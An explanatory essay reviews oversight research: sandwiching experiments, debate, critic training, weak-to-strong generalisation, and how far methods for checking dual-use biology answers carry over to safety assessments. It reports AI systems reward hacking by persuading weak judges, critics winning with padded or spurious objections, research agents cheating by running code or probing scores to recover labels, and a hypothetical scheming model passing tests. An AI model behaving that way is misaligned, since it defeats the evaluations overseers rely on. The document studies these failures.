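Trusted access mainly reduces the chance that a user is malicious, but it does not make anyone better at estimating how much uplift an answer gives. Anthropic's broad block on biology restricted nearly everything, and the August rewrite released mostly harmless questions, so neither required that estimate. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it did not have to prove that the biology was dangerous.

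This is often a sensible way to run a service, since nobody can read intent from a request and a company has to act within seconds, with many false alarms for each true case. But the company can make a good decision about access without finding out whether anyone could have judged the answer correctly, so the decision is little evidence either way.

Some difficult judgements remain. Marshall and colleagues recommend that models refuse the most dangerous tier of requests from nearly everyone and open the middle tier to verified scientists, so experts still have to tell the two tiers apart. Anthropic also has to judge the uplift of each new model as a whole. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model behind Fable 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This judgement determines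 which safeguards the model needs, but Anthropic makes it once per release, not for each answer.

Progress on wider access has been slow. When Anthropic later announced free subscriptions for scientists, it said biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to its Opus models for now. By then, an access programme it is developing with the US government for the stronger Mythos models had enrolled its first participants.

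### What the work builds

The work gives companies several useful things, whether or not they would help with outputs that nobody can check. One is a network of specialists who know how AI models behave. The 15 specialists who wrote BioTIER's requests all have doctorates and experience in relevant fields, and the test's risk categories came from a partnership with RAND, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others. A company that has already found and vetted such people can consult them quickly when a new kind of request appears. But so far these specialists have mostly written and sorted requests, and they have much less practice scoring a model's answers for uplift.

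This work also produces written criteria. Anthropic's cybersecurity list is specific enough for an outside expert to object to a particular entry, and the company has asked for such objections. When it changed its rule on finding vulnerabilities, readers could see exactly what was different. Written rules also let a company test whether two reviewers apply them the same way, which is difficult if each relies on a private sense of danger. However, agreement between reviewers doesn't show that the rules are correct.

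Companies have also developed a way to escalate unusual cases. In the chikungunya case, a blocked request led to a review, then a wider investigation, and finally to bans and to warnings for other AI companies and government authorities. Investigators can combine many conversations and accounts, which helps them detect plans split across harmless-looking requests. But they often have to rely on signs of concealment, so they may not notice someone who hides nothing.

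Escalation depends on records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic keeps all traffic to these two models for 30 days. Anthropic argues that it needs such data to detect misuse. Wybitul warns that linking people's identities to their questions creates risks of surveillance and leaks.

Outside audits need less private data, since testers can resend the same requests and compare the results. SecureBio now does this regularly. It found that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the risky requests in early October 2026 and about 80% in early November. A report published at the model's launch could not have included this change.

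## Which oversight methods have been tested where experts can check the answer?

Companies mostly use rules, filters and access checks to avoid judging difficult answers one at a time. Scalable oversight aims to help people judge those answers, even when they know less than the AI. To find out whether such a method works, researchers have to know whether the verdicts people reach with it are right. They can't know this when nobody can check the output, and when the output is easy to check, people don't need the help.

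Outputs that experts can check are useful stand-ins for outputs no one can check. Non-experts can't judge them unaided, so their position is similar to that of people overseeing an AI that knows more than anyone. Experts can then say which of the non-experts' verdicts were wrong.

### The first sandwiching experiment

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments of this kind in 2021. The proposal became known as sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'.

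Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, explain this kind of test with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on much outdated or false material. People without medical training try to get only sound advice from it, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. Doctors examine the advice only once the non-experts believe they have succeeded. If the advice is bad, the researchers change the method and start again. They hope to find a method that non-experts can apply correctly the first time, because nobody will be able to correct them when the model surpasses every expert.

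Bowman and colleagues then ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants chatted with a fixed model instead of retraining it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each group had five people, who answered 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it.

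| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals using the model closed more than half of the gap between unaided people and experts. They learned to trust the model on single facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each possible answer in a separate conversation so that the model couldn't repeat itself. In the reading task, they asked for quotations they could look up in the story.

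The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Bowman and colleagues also left out one person from each group because these two scored 84% and 89% without help and so did not need the model's knowledge. When the combined vote on the exam questions had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues did not think the method was good enough for high-stakes decisions.

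Bowkis and colleagues restated the idea in 2026 when they proposed experiments on "relative" hard-to-supervise tasks to compare ways of organising human reviewers as well as ways of using AI. They also suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff, since the solution is known but the model hasn't seen it. In another proposal, one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team looks for them with an AI's help. The first team knows which errors it planted, so the contest needs no outside expert to judge whether the second team found them.

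### Questions that searching doesn't answer

A sandwiching experiment fails if the non-experts already know the answers or can look them up. David Rein and colleagues designed GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions published in 2023, to prevent this. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, experts with doctorates scored 65%, while skilled non-experts scored 34% even with access to the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so searching helped the non-experts very little.

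Models have since overtaken both groups. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), which tracks scores on the most widely used 198 questions, lists a top result of 95.45%. Vals AI no longer tests new models on them because scores have levelled off near the maximum. A leading model therefore can't take the middle place in a sandwiching experiment on these questions, between non-experts and experts, unless researchers weaken it or tell it to argue for wrong answers.

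Because the experts scored 65%, a single specialist who marked the non-experts' answers from memory could get about a third of the marks wrong. GPQA works as a test only with an answer key that someone prepared more carefully than a specialist can answer one question in an exam. The Virology Capabilities Test depends on its key even more, since virologists do much worse on it.

### Trusting the model is hard to beat

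Someone who accepts everything a model says will be right exactly as often as the model is. An oversight method has to do better than this to be worth using. For questions with two possible answers, a reviewer's accuracy is

*accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r*

where *a* is the share of the model's answers that are right, *f* is the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly rejects and *r* is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches. This is higher than *a* only if *r*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). If the model is right 75% of the time, the reviewer must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the model is right 95% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to do so. Oversight by this measure gets harder as models improve, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same.

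Bowman and colleagues' participants beat the model, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Confirmation bias* that they may have done so by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, rather than by judging its answers well. If a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, this strategy would score 30% + 70% × 60%, or 72%, even if the person never noticed a mistake in the model's answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy would score 96.5%, a gain of only 1.5 points. The gain would disappear once the model correctly answered every question the person could answer.

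Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy in the original conversations. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second data set, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to go with better answers. But people probably asked more about questions they found difficult, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning did harm. The reading task showed no such pattern, so the explanation covers only part of the original result.

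Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), subjects that few participants would know. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions and could talk to GPT-3.5. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from about 55% before the conversation to 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better to always accept its answers.

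Half of these participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. This did not significantly change overall accuracy, but it helped when the model's own answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues also examined 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model had originally chosen the wrong one. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Those 40 participants were overseeing the model, but their methods might not work on one that is consistently wrong or skilfully deceptive.

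In the second experiment, people had more time and better tools. The 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of things to look into, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%.

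Doing the research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains some true statements, and confirming one of them may have made people trust the whole answer more. Confidence in wrong answers also rose among participants who received a $15 bonus for each correct answer. All participants had recorded their own first impression before they saw the model's answer, but this didn't prevent the bias.

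Ten more people researched the questions without any AI and scored 73%, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but good researchers may do worse once they have seen a plausible answer.

The help was also weak, because experts judged that only about 40% of the questions on GPT-4's lists would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. In the published version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) write that their results apply to the simple methods they tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Both models are also old. A better model could write more useful lists, but its wrong answers would probably be more convincing too.

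### Debate

The first experiment, which gave arguments for both answers, used a very short form of debate, an oversight method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. In debate, two copies of a model defend different answers, and a person or weaker model decides which answer is right. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If they are, a judge who could not have found an error alone may still recognise it when the other copy points it out.

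Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones). Each participant chose a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and then chose again. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

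Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. It did not improve in a comparison group, where participants questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the two statements, the false one in half of the cases. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing would score 50%. The group that read debates also started about ten points lower, so the two groups differed by only nine points at the end. Another group read a debate and then answered a related question on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which was not significantly better than chance. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no domain expert checked their statements, so the experiment has non-experts and a knowledgeable model, but relies on the researchers' own understanding of ten technical subjects in place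 of domain experts.

Judges who read a debate about a statement were right more often when they were highly confident. They were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. A company could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest to specialists, though a quarter of the confident verdicts would still be wrong.

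AI judges responded differently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Researchers often use a weaker model in place of the non-expert because experiments with people are slow and expensive, but Carro and colleagues' results suggest a debate format that works for one kind of judge may not work for the other.

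### Training a model through debate

Developers could also use debate during training, where an unreliable judge does more damage. A model rewarded for convincing a judge can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this using mathematics problems. One copy of a model solved a problem, a second copy criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the final answer was right. If the judge gave the solver a score of *r*, between 0 and 1, the critic received 1 − *r*, so each could gain only at the other's expense.

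The judge never saw the correct answers, but the researchers did and could measure the solver's true accuracy. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy at mathematics eventually fell, so it was getting better at persuading the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before and the solver kept its accuracy for much longer.

Adding a critic raised the solver's peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. This is a form of performance gap recovered, but the gap is between a weak judge and an answer key rather than between non-experts and experts. The more useful result is that accuracy held up as training continued, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

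The researchers also had to limit how much critics could write. In early runs without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the length swayed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but they also kept critics from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to learn to fool the judge unless developers add a restriction like this. In a similar experiment by another group, accuracy rose, but critics also learned to win with spurious objections.

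### When a single critique is enough

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined which part of a debate helps a weak judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Programs checked the solutions independently. The researchers averaged each judge's scores for recognising right answers and for recognising wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would score badly.

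In three of the five combinations of stronger and weaker models tested, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the model that had solved the problem. The critic made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges wrongly approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the incorrect answers and were about as likely to approve correct ones as they were without the critic.

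The combinations succeeded only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two combinations that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less once a critic had joined in, summarising the disagreement instead of testing who was right. Elasky and colleagues treat these two conditions as a hypothesis because they have only five combinations.

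A single critique produced most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This makes the method cheaper and easier to use with people. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier studies, critiques written by models also helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist.

The second condition may be difficult to meet in biology. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, a judge can run the program to check. If a critic claims that a laboratory protocol uses the wrong temperature, a layperson can only look for a source that confirms it, and Recchia and colleagues' participants were not good at such research. A specialist could check the claim, and the critique might save the specialist time, but the method would still need an expert.

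### Specialists who can only say what is wrong

Some outputs cross so many fields that no single person can judge them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate a model's accuracy using people who each understand one part. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still say that it isn't heart disease. The method uses many such statements to estimate accuracy without anyone knowing the right answers.

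The basic calculation is short. Suppose each question has *K* possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and a specialist rules out one of the wrong answers at random. If the model is right, the specialist never rules out its answer. If it is wrong, the specialist rules out its answer with probability 1/(*K* − 1). The share of questions on which the specialist contradicts the model, *c*, is therefore (1 − accuracy)/(*K* − 1) on average, which gives

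*accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × c*

With five possible diagnoses and contradictions in 5% of cases, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.05, or 80%. Each statement carries less information than a full answer, so in this example the researchers would need almost five times as many statements as full answers to get an equally precise estimate.

The calculation also depends on specialists ruling out wrong answers at random. Real specialists would probably rule out the most obviously wrong answers, which a good model rarely gives. The model's subtler errors would then go uncontradicted, and the estimate would be too high. The researchers report evaluating language models this way and using such statements to improve an AI system automatically. But the method estimates how often a model is right over many questions and can't confirm any one answer.

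An attack plan also crosses several fields. A specialist who understands only one essential stage could in principle show that the plan wouldn't work as written. Showing that it would work is much harder, because even if five specialists each find no fault with their own stage, the plan may still fail for a reason none of them considered.

### Combining several judges

Instead of dividing a question among specialists, researchers can put the whole question to several non-experts. Carro and colleagues compared different ways of doing this after a debate:

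| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion between one person and two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The votes combine judgements that people made separately, and the weighted vote was the most accurate method in the experiment. Some improvement is expected from arithmetic alone. If three independent judges are each right 57.6% of the time, their majority is right about 61% of the time. Discussion after the debate did not reliably improve accuracy, whether people talked to one another or to AI models.

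Discussion could even mislead AI judges standing in for people. Carro and colleagues formed panels of seven copies of the same model and gave some of them a false belief. Judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while judges in a wrong minority corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels made up of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion in these panels mostly moved judges towards the truth. The mixed panels also had more varied instructions, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped. In panels of three copies, requiring unanimity lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

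Recchia and colleagues cite a broader review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 on people making decisions with an AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Working together usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no average loss. Even so, the overall pattern is discouraging for oversight of very capable models, which are by definition better than the people overseeing them.

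### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Most of these experiments record only whether a judge reached the right verdict. A judge can reject a flawed argument because it sounds arrogant, or because they mistake a correct step for an error. That judge would be scored as correct but would probably accept a flawed argument that was better written.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know where the errors are. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five data sets of long worked answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a group of subjects that includes law, surgery and Lojban. Experts marked the answers as correct or flawed, and for most flawed answers they recorded what the error was or where it occurred. Researchers can then score a judge separately on spotting that an answer is flawed and on finding the flaw the expert found. One set of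 programming examples contains only arguments that reach the right verdict on a piece of code but misidentify its errors, so a judge who checks only the verdict would approve all of them.

This kind of ground truth takes a lot of expert work. For the surgery questions alone, experts assessed more than 2,000 sentences. They also discarded material that was ambiguous or otherwise unfit for use, keeping 222 of 319 medical answers and 120 of 192 sets of Lojban answers as reliable. Researchers collecting similar data about dangerous biology would probably also lose a good part of it, especially because experts in that field often disagree.

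The second score also relies on an AI, a language model that decides whether the judge's description of an error matches the expert's. Comparing descriptions is easier than finding the error, since the model is given the expert's description. But the grader that Pencharz and colleagues tested was too lenient even with an expert's rubric.

### Dual-use judgements

None of these experiments asked non-experts to judge whether an answer would give someone real uplift. The research has drawn on dual-use fields more for questions than for methods. GPQA includes graduate-level biology and chemistry, and the debates about mirror life touched on its safety, but participants judged which statement was true, not whether it was safe to share.

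Zhang and colleagues' study of beginners is the closest thing to a sandwiching experiment in dual-use biology, although it was designed to measure uplift. On the molecular biology test, beginners with AI scored only about half as well as the best model did alone. As an oversight experiment, this would count as a failure, because the beginners would have done better by copying that model's answers.

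Judging uplift also differs from the tasks in these experiments. The experiments' questions have definite answers that can go in an answer key, so they are closer to what Bowkis and colleagues call crisp tasks. Whether a paragraph of virology would materially help a novice is a fuzzy question on which specialists may disagree. An experiment could use the specialists' majority view as its answer key, but some of those answers would be wrong.

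Errors in the answer key make a good method look worse than it is. If the key is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and its errors are unrelated to the non-experts' errors, a method that raises accuracy from 60% to 80% will appear to raise it from 56% to 68%. Researchers can make up for this with a larger experiment, but not if non-experts and specialists make the same mistakes, perhaps because both overrate answers that sound technical. A method that taught non-experts to share the specialists' mistakes would then score better than one that taught them to avoid them.

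## Would these methods carry over to outputs no one can check?

Work on outputs that experts can check could produce three things that might also help with outputs no one can check. The most general is a procedure, such as debate, that people could apply to new kinds of questions. The second is a trained judge, a model that scores answers, which researchers would hope also scores harder answers correctly. The third is an institution's capacity, including specialists, written criteria and audits. Any of these might carry over without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

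### What the two settings share

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra proposed sandwiching as a small version of the long-term problem, which researchers could study while experts could still check the results.

Dual-use judgements and safety assessments have much in common. Both need expertise that few people have. Both rely on proxies, because researchers can't start an epidemic to measure uplift or release a dangerous system to see what it does. In both cases, an error could kill many people, and a company has to decide before anyone knows the truth.

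Judging dual-use risk most resembles checking outputs no one can check when a company judges the uplift of a whole model before releasing it. The company may combine knowledge tests, laboratory trials and expert opinion, none of which measures real misuse. This is more like a safety assessment than a decision about one user's question.

But problems that share difficulties may still need different solutions. Flying and surgery both require scarce skill, and mistakes in either can kill. Hospitals borrowed checklists from aviation, but knowing how to fly a plane doesn't prepare someone to perform surgery.

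### How much the differences matter

Researchers can score a dual-use judgement against those of specialists, whose performance is a ceiling that non-experts can approach. The most serious difference is that outputs no one can check have no such ceiling. A debate might still lead people to the right verdict on a safety assessment, but nobody could confirm it, so they would have to trust debate because of its record on other questions. The dual-use ceiling is uncertain too. Experts' ratings of two iGEM projects each covered four of the five possible scores, and when experts disagree that much, it isn't clear what matching them would mean.

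The adversary is also different. In dual-use work it is usually a user who disguises a request, and a company can ban that user. In catastrophic misalignment it may be the system whose work people are judging. Such a system might write much of the evidence about itself, learn which arguments reviewers accept, and behave well whenever it recognises a test. Debate experiments imitate this by telling a model to defend a false answer, but that model has no hidden aim of its own.

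The problem would remain even without this adversary. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, and still think the agents could produce safety assessments that are convincing but wrong.

The question also takes a different form. A filter releases or withholds an answer, and in doubtful cases it can send the request to a weaker model. A safety assessment is a long argument, and its readers have to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Sorting requests probably teaches people little about weighing such an argument. Judging the uplift of a whole model should teach them more, but companies do this only once per release.

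Companies can often correct dual-use errors. Anthropic, for example, narrowed Fable 5's biology block in the weeks after its release. But they can do this mainly for false positives, which are harmless requests that were blocked. A company may never hear about a harmful answer, and it couldn't undo an epidemic that the answer helped cause.

People also disagree about how easily alignment errors can be corrected. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. He expects progress to remain smooth, with no single new model giving its owner a decisive advantage. Bowkis and colleagues answer that an overly optimistic assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. If Garriga-Alonso is right, the two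 settings are more alike in how easily errors can be corrected, at least while models improve gradually.

### Ten reports and one false assumption

Debate is the best-studied procedure that might carry over. It narrows a dispute to one step that a judge can decide, which suits deductive arguments because they fail if any step is false. But a safety assessment combines many uncertain pieces of evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues say that existing oversight procedures have no satisfactory way to combine them when the uncertainties are related. A judge could therefore answer every smaller question correctly and still reach the wrong overall assessment.

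Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start by giving a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Researchers then write several reports, each describing a test that the model passed. Each test depends on a main assumption, such as that the model can't tell a test from real use, and each assumption has a 10% chance of being false. A safe model always passes. A scheming model passes a quarter of the time if the assumption is true, and always passes if it is false.

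After *n* passed tests, the chance that the model is scheming is

*P(scheming) = 0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8)*

where *q* is the chance that a scheming model would pass all *n*. If every report relies on a separate assumption, *q* is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25)ⁿ, or 0.325ⁿ. If they all rely on the same one, *q* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25ⁿ.

| Reassuring reports | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
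|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.0003% | 2.4% |

The individual reports are equally reliable in both columns. But someone who treated ten reports that share an assumption as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 7,000. Further reports would hardly help, because the risk can't fall below 2.4% while the assumption remains in doubt. Investigating the assumption would help much more. If researchers could reduce the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the risk would fall to about 0.25%. Someone who knew the assumption was false would learn nothing from the ten reports and would still put the risk at 20%.

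Bowkis and colleagues describe three sources of such correlations. AI agents may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and a whole line of research may share methods and concepts. Some correlations are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others are hidden, and a group of papers can be correlated even if no two of them are. Correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

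Assessments of uplift have a milder version of the same problem. Many written biology tests rely on the assumption that good answers on paper lead to success in the laboratory, so high scores on several tests are not independent warnings. But researchers can test this assumption with a laboratory trial using a harmless organism, as Hong and colleagues did. Dual-use work could therefore give institutions practice in finding and directly testing assumptions that many results share.

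### Errors that survive review

Training an AI to win approval makes safety assessments harder still, because it changes which errors remain. Suppose 100 reports contain one error each, 90 of them ordinary and 10 subtle. A reviewer who catches 90% of the ordinary errors and 10% of the subtle ones will find 82 and miss 18. If training removes all the ordinary errors and leaves the subtle ones, the same reviewer will find one error and miss nine.

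The reports have improved, since only half as many errors get past the reviewer. But the reviewer's success rate has fallen from 82% to 10%, and readers can't tell this from the reports. Someone who relied on the old rate would see that the reviewer caught one error and conclude that it probably missed none, when it had missed nine. If training also made subtle errors more common, the reports could get worse while appearing to improve.

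AI errors may also be unlike the ones reviewers know from human work. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", a file name that could reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Agents may eventually also design the measures of success, and a flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that tries to improve results on it.

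Optimising for approval affects dual-use work too. OpenAI trains models on scores for how harmful their answers are, and a model could learn to write answers that only look safe to the grader. But specialists can review a sample of answers and measure how often the grader is wrong, as the petunia experiment showed. If no one can check an output, a second review might only repeat the mistake.

Debate could help if a critic pointed out the subtle errors. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, adding a critic kept a model accurate for longer under a weak judge. But a safety assessment raises questions such as how much can be learned about one model from an experiment on another that was deliberately misaligned. Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some of these questions even after a debate has isolated them. Breaking up the assessment would still help if each part were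 easier to judge than the whole, but the researchers consider that an open question.

Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's oversight research focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 without much progress. His team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has correct labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods have little to improve. The evidence that debate transfers is therefore much better for problems with definite answers than for the judgements in a safety assessment.

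### Weak teachers and strong students

A trained judge would have to learn from outputs that people can check, then score outputs that they can't. Bowkis and colleagues call the checkable task a training proxy and the uncheckable one the true task. For example, developers might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it would also learn to design better ones. They couldn't directly measure whether this had worked, because they would have no reliable way to score the new tests.

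Researchers therefore study generalisation in settings where they secretly know the answers. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced an experiment called weak-to-strong generalisation. As *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains, a weak model takes the place of human supervisors and a strong model takes the place of a superhuman one. The strong model, or student, trains on labels from the weak model, its teacher. Researchers then compare it with a copy trained on the correct labels:

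*performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (copy trained on correct labels − teacher)*

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. Students often outperform their teachers, which is good evidence that a supervisor's ability need not strictly limit the student's.

Whether this extends to human supervisors depends on the kind of mistakes they make. A student can learn to ignore random errors because they follow no pattern. But if a teacher overrates every answer that sounds technical, the student can learn that rule as easily as the correct rule. Human judgements of hard-to-supervise tasks are systematically wrong by definition, so they are closer to the second case.

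Several newer methods try to identify which of a teacher's labels are good. The 2025 study's method, RAVEN, learns how much to trust each of several weak teachers, starting with examples on which they agree. Starting there makes sense unless the teachers share a mistake. *Trust Functions* (2026) instead uses a teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels are right. Each trained student can then teach the next, and the gains accumulate. But learning to make such predictions normally requires some examples with known answers, which an uncheckable task lacks.

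In similar work, *DC-W2S* (2026) trains a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of an argument, for biological reasoning. Its method is meant to select the most useful examples from unreliable labels. Such a model might help specialists with long technical answers, but success in biology would not show that it could judge research on scheming.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents work on the weak-to-strong problem. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000.

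The result did not carry over consistently. The agents' best idea also worked on mathematics and programming, but another idea worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the score by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the larger model knew, and don't regard the small gain as a fundamental limit.

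The agents also found ways to cheat. In the programming task, some ran the code to find out whether it worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the resulting scores to work out the correct labels. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. Wen and colleagues can still understand the agents' ideas and check them quickly, but they expect ideas that are harder to verify if developers reward only results.

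Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports more success with a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to fix alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 could see from benchmark scores which fixes worked, so it did not have to judge the stronger model unaided.

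### From easy questions to hard ones

Another line of research trains models on easy questions with reliable answers and tests them on harder ones. Early results were promising. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy data worked almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data. Some of the best evidence that a judge's ability can transfer comes from Sun and colleagues, who found in the same year that reward models, which score answers, could generalise to harder problems even when models trained directly on easy answers did not.

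Kordi and colleagues then measured difficulty more finely. They used results from thousands of language models and a formula from educational testing:

*P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))*

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit above the difficulty. The researchers sorted the questions in each of six data sets into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group and tested them on the others.

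Training generalised best to neighbouring groups and less well as the gap grew. When the gap was large, training sometimes made a model worse. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar limit in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Models trained on hard problems could also solve easy ones, but models trained on easy problems did not generalise to hard ones.

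These results offer some support for working on outputs that experts can check. If models generalise best to tasks close in difficulty to those they were trained on, a judge trained on virology might be better prepared for a safety assessment than one trained only on insults. But Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. Dual-use questions may therefore fall between insults and safety assessments in difficulty for people but not for models.

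In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested easy-to-hard methods under less favourable conditions. They also tested unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out what a model knows without any correct labels. One such method searches a model's internal activity for a pattern that gives opposite answers to contradictory statements, in the hope that the pattern represents truth.

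Other patterns can be easier to find than correctness. Adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five. Most methods sorted a set of political statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were true. A judge of dual-use answers could similarly learn to recognise alarming vocabulary instead of uplift.

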